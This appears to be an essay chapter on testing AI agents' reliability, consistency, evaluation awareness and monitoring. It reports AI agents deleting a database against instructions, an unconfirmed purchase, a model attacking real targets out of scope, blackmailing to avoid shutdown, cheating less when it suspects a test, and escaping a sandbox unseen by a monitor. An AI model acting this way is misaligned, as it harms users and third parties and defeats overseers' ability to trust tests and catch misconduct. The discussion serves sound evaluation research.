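A test made of questions leaves out much of what can go wrong when a model acts. Rabanser and colleagues describe a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator made without the user's confirmation.

Researchers used two benchmarks to measure the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier work had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail.

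Over those two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, even though the models became much more accurate. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some failed when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. The study used two benchmarks and only one set-up for each, so agents built differently might do better. Companies have also released stronger models since.

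A consistent agent may still be a bad one. On one of the scores, an agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task has a consistency of (2*p* − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

Even when consistency goes with correctness, accepting the most consistent answers may not be safe. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Wu and colleagues found that a right answer had a higher consistency score than a wrong one 82% of the time. But the models got most of the questions wrong, so if a user had accepted only answers above a consistency threshold, about 39% of them would have been right, averaged over the possible thresholds. A consistency score that works well in a subject the model mostly knows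 can therefore be nearly useless in one it mostly doesn't.

Inconsistency is more useful as a reason to involve a person. Faghih and colleagues found conflicting results in up to 47% of sets of reworded questions, depending on the model and subject. A user could ask important questions in several ways and send them to a person whenever the answers differ, though for some models and subjects that would mean sending nearly half of them.

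### Knowing the subject and doing something else

The tests in the earlier sections measure whether a model can work out the right answer, not what it will try to do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into computers by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that limit hacking by Anthropic's generally available models were off.

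Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulations to recreate the incident in which the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they depend on. In the simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, but the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

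A tester who had asked only about the consequences of an attack would have recorded a correct answer to a what-if question. The model could predict the harm but went ahead anyway. Rabanser and colleagues warn of a similar limit to their own scores, since an agent can be consistent and judge its chances of success well while pursuing a goal its user doesn't share. Before giving an agent the power to cause harm, a tester therefore has to put it in situations where it could do so and observe what it does.

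### Training to the test

If developers train a model on the same kinds of situation that testers use, its score can become a less reliable measure of the ability being tested. Likewise, if a developer rewards a model whenever two of its answers agree, agreement is no longer good evidence that both answers come from the same understanding of the subject.

In the experiments described earlier, training for consistency often made models more accurate, but some models got worse at one kind of problem, and one small model learned to copy its first answer. A developer who trains for consistency should therefore report accuracy on kinds of questions the training left out.

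*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but its rate of misbehavior on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its values, and to about 1% when they used nearly three times as much text.

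Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered other situations, so the last figure alone makes the problem look closer to solved than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

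Kutasov and colleagues got better results when they instead trained the model on conversations they had written, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These conversations differ greatly from the test, where the AI itself faces the dilemma and can act. Training on them produced the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better in the separate audits. The researchers think it helped to teach the reasons for good behavior as well as the behavior itself.

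This resembles the difference between the crammer and the solver, but in conduct rather than physics. The researchers could tell the two kinds of training apart only because they had kept some tests separate. A perfect score on questions the developer used for training would give the clock company weak grounds for handing over the rods. The company should write some of its own questions from its design sheets and keep them private.

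### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's findings from testing models before their release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested.

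It is harmless for a model to consider that it might be in a test, as long as it then does what it would have done anyway. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure whether behavior changes, using the closely related Claude Fable 5.2. On a task with an obvious way to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results tentative, but if it holds up, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make test results a poor guide to ordinary use.

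Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside the model. In its audits, a judge rated how far internal signs of test awareness were connected to the model's choices. The judge found a connection in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this leaves open the most important question, which is whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much.

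Outside testers have had the same problem. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, found no serious misbehavior in early tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But according to Anthropic's report on the model, quoted by Ivanov, the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo thought the results gave little evidence either way. AISI found that two other Claude models did not try to sabotage safety research on their own initiative, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognized the evaluation.

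Suspicion matters less in a test of ability. If a model calculates the right rod length during a test, it can calculate rod lengths, even if it suspects that it is being tested. The test may understate the model's ability if the model deliberately does badly, but it can't overstate that ability unless the model has access to the answers. Suspicion can still undermine the inference from what a model can do to what it will do when nobody seems to be checking.

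A tester can repeat peralice's comparison by running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. A large difference is a reason not to rely on the good result. If there is no difference, the model may have recognized the test both times, so it is worth continuing to observe it in real work, starting with jobs where a mistake would do little harm and someone can reverse it.

Many companies do this with a second AI system that watches the first, but these monitors miss things. In another of AISI's tests, researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated restricted environment while a monitor inspected their actions but not their reasoning. Where protection was weakest, 凤凰网 reports, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run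 in six. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring is most useful where harm would take many visible steps, and a company shouldn't treat it as equivalent to checking the result.

### Results that need no trust in the model

For some tasks, these doubts about the model don't matter. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently with addition and multiplication. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. If Lean accepts a proof, it makes no difference whether the model understood the mathematics, got there by luck, suspected a test or had learned to please its graders.

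Tomašev and colleagues call this "trustless" delegation, and give checking software by formal proof as another example. People still have to trust the checker and whoever wrote down what the model had to prove, but they no longer have to trust the model. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, a model could prove that a pendulum's period doesn't depend on how far it swings, if the statement assumed a pull exactly proportional to the displacement. The proof would be valid, but a clockmaker who applied it to wide swings would get the wrong time.

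A person therefore has to read the statement and its assumptions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. The same division of labor can work outside mathematics whenever an answer is hard to find but easy to check. The clock company can rely on a rod length after timing the pendulum, even if the model got the length from the believer's rule. The timing checks only that rod, so the company should not infer that the model's next length will also be right.

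Tomašev and colleagues note that for high-stakes work, careful monitoring may be so expensive that a person is cheaper than an AI agent. Open-ended research is also hard to check, because a reviewer may have to repeat much of the work to tell whether its conclusions are sound.

### Whether a good record is enough

The argument for asking whether a model understands, even if it has a long record of success, is strongest for new cases that nobody can check. Suppose a clock company receives an order for a pendulum clock that will run on the Moon. One model has stored the right rod length for every clock the company has made, and another works the lengths out. Their records are identical, but only the second can calculate that the new rod should be about a sixth as long. If it understands clocks more broadly, its answer might also include a warning that the Moon's extreme temperatures will change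 the rod's length, a problem nobody had thought to put in a test.

A defender of records can reply that the company can discover this difference by asking both models about the Moon and adding their answers to the record. A verdict of understanding that rests entirely on test results adds no evidence to them. People also rely on many things without knowing why they work. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation.

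The reply is convincing for work that keeps producing the same kinds of case. A record from a mix of cases like those the model will face, including mistakes found later, is better evidence than any judgment about understanding. But the record doesn't determine which new cases are similar enough to the old ones. Knowing how aspirin works helped scientists understand why small doses prevent blood clots, which they could not have learned from a record of treated headaches. The understanding in that case belonged to the scientists, and a tester who knows how a model produces its answers can likewise apply its record to new cases a little further from the old ones than a tester who has only counted successes.

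Understanding is a reason to expect a model to succeed on new cases, but success on a sample of those cases is a stronger one. We let human experts act on their understanding in unfamiliar situations, but we have long experience of which abilities people tend to have together and what mistakes they make. We have much less of this experience with models. Evidence that a model understands may justify asking it for advice on a new case where nobody can check the result and a mistake would be serious, but it hardly justifies letting the model act alone.

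A model would be safer to leave unsupervised if it could recognize such cases and hand them back. Rabanser and colleagues tested something close to this by asking agents, after each task, how confident they were that they had succeeded. Recent models were better than earlier ones at matching their average confidence to their average success rate. On τ-bench, they were also generally better at giving higher confidence to tasks they had completed correctly than to those they had failed. On GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended, they were not noticeably better at this, and some of the newest were worse.
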